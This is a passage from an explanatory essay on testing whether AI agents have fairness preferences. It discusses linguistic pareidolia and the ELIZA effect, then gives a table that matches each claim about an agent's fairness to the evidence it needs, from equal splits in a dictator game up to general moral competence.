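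For this reason, more fluent answers don't help much by themselves. Freire and colleagues coin the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a mind behind text that merely resembles what a mind would produce, as people see faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding, and a better chatbot could make the illusion stronger. Freire and colleagues add that some claims about a system's psychology may still be right, and they recommend assessing each capacity separately.

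With artificial agents, however, testers can collect evidence that nobody could collect about a person. They can copy an agent a thousand times and give each copy a different question, retrain it without the partner's payoff in its reward, or change its internal activity and see whether its gift changes. They can read Blue's reward in the program, so they don't have to infer its motive from behaviour. An agent could therefore in principle meet a higher standard of evidence than any human dictator has.

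### What a tester can claim, and what she needs to show

The claims below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent splits money equally in this game | Results from many trained agents or, for a language model, many wordings and repeated answers |
| The agent gives up money to do so | Equal splits in a dictator game after enough training to learn that keeping everything earns more money, and no gift to an empty seat |
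| The agent has a stable preference for equality | Consistent choices at different prices and stakes, and correct predictions of its choices in a game that the tester did not use to estimate the preference |
| The agent acquired this preference by itself | All of the above from an agent whose reward has no term for anyone else's payoff and whose designers did not train it on examples of equal splits |
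| The agent models how people trade money against fairness | Correct predictions for a named human population, including how people react to a proposer's intentions and to an option to take money |
| The agent is competent about fairness | Splits that change with work, need and ownership but not with the day, the wording or the order of the options, in cases that are new to it |
| The agent acts on the reasons it gives | A different split when the tester removes the fact that the agent gave as its reason |
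| The agent recognises questions of fairness | Unprompted identification of unfair treatment, including between other people, in ordinary records or events |
| The agent has moral competence in general | Similar results for honesty, harm and other moral matters, judged by the standards of more than one culture |
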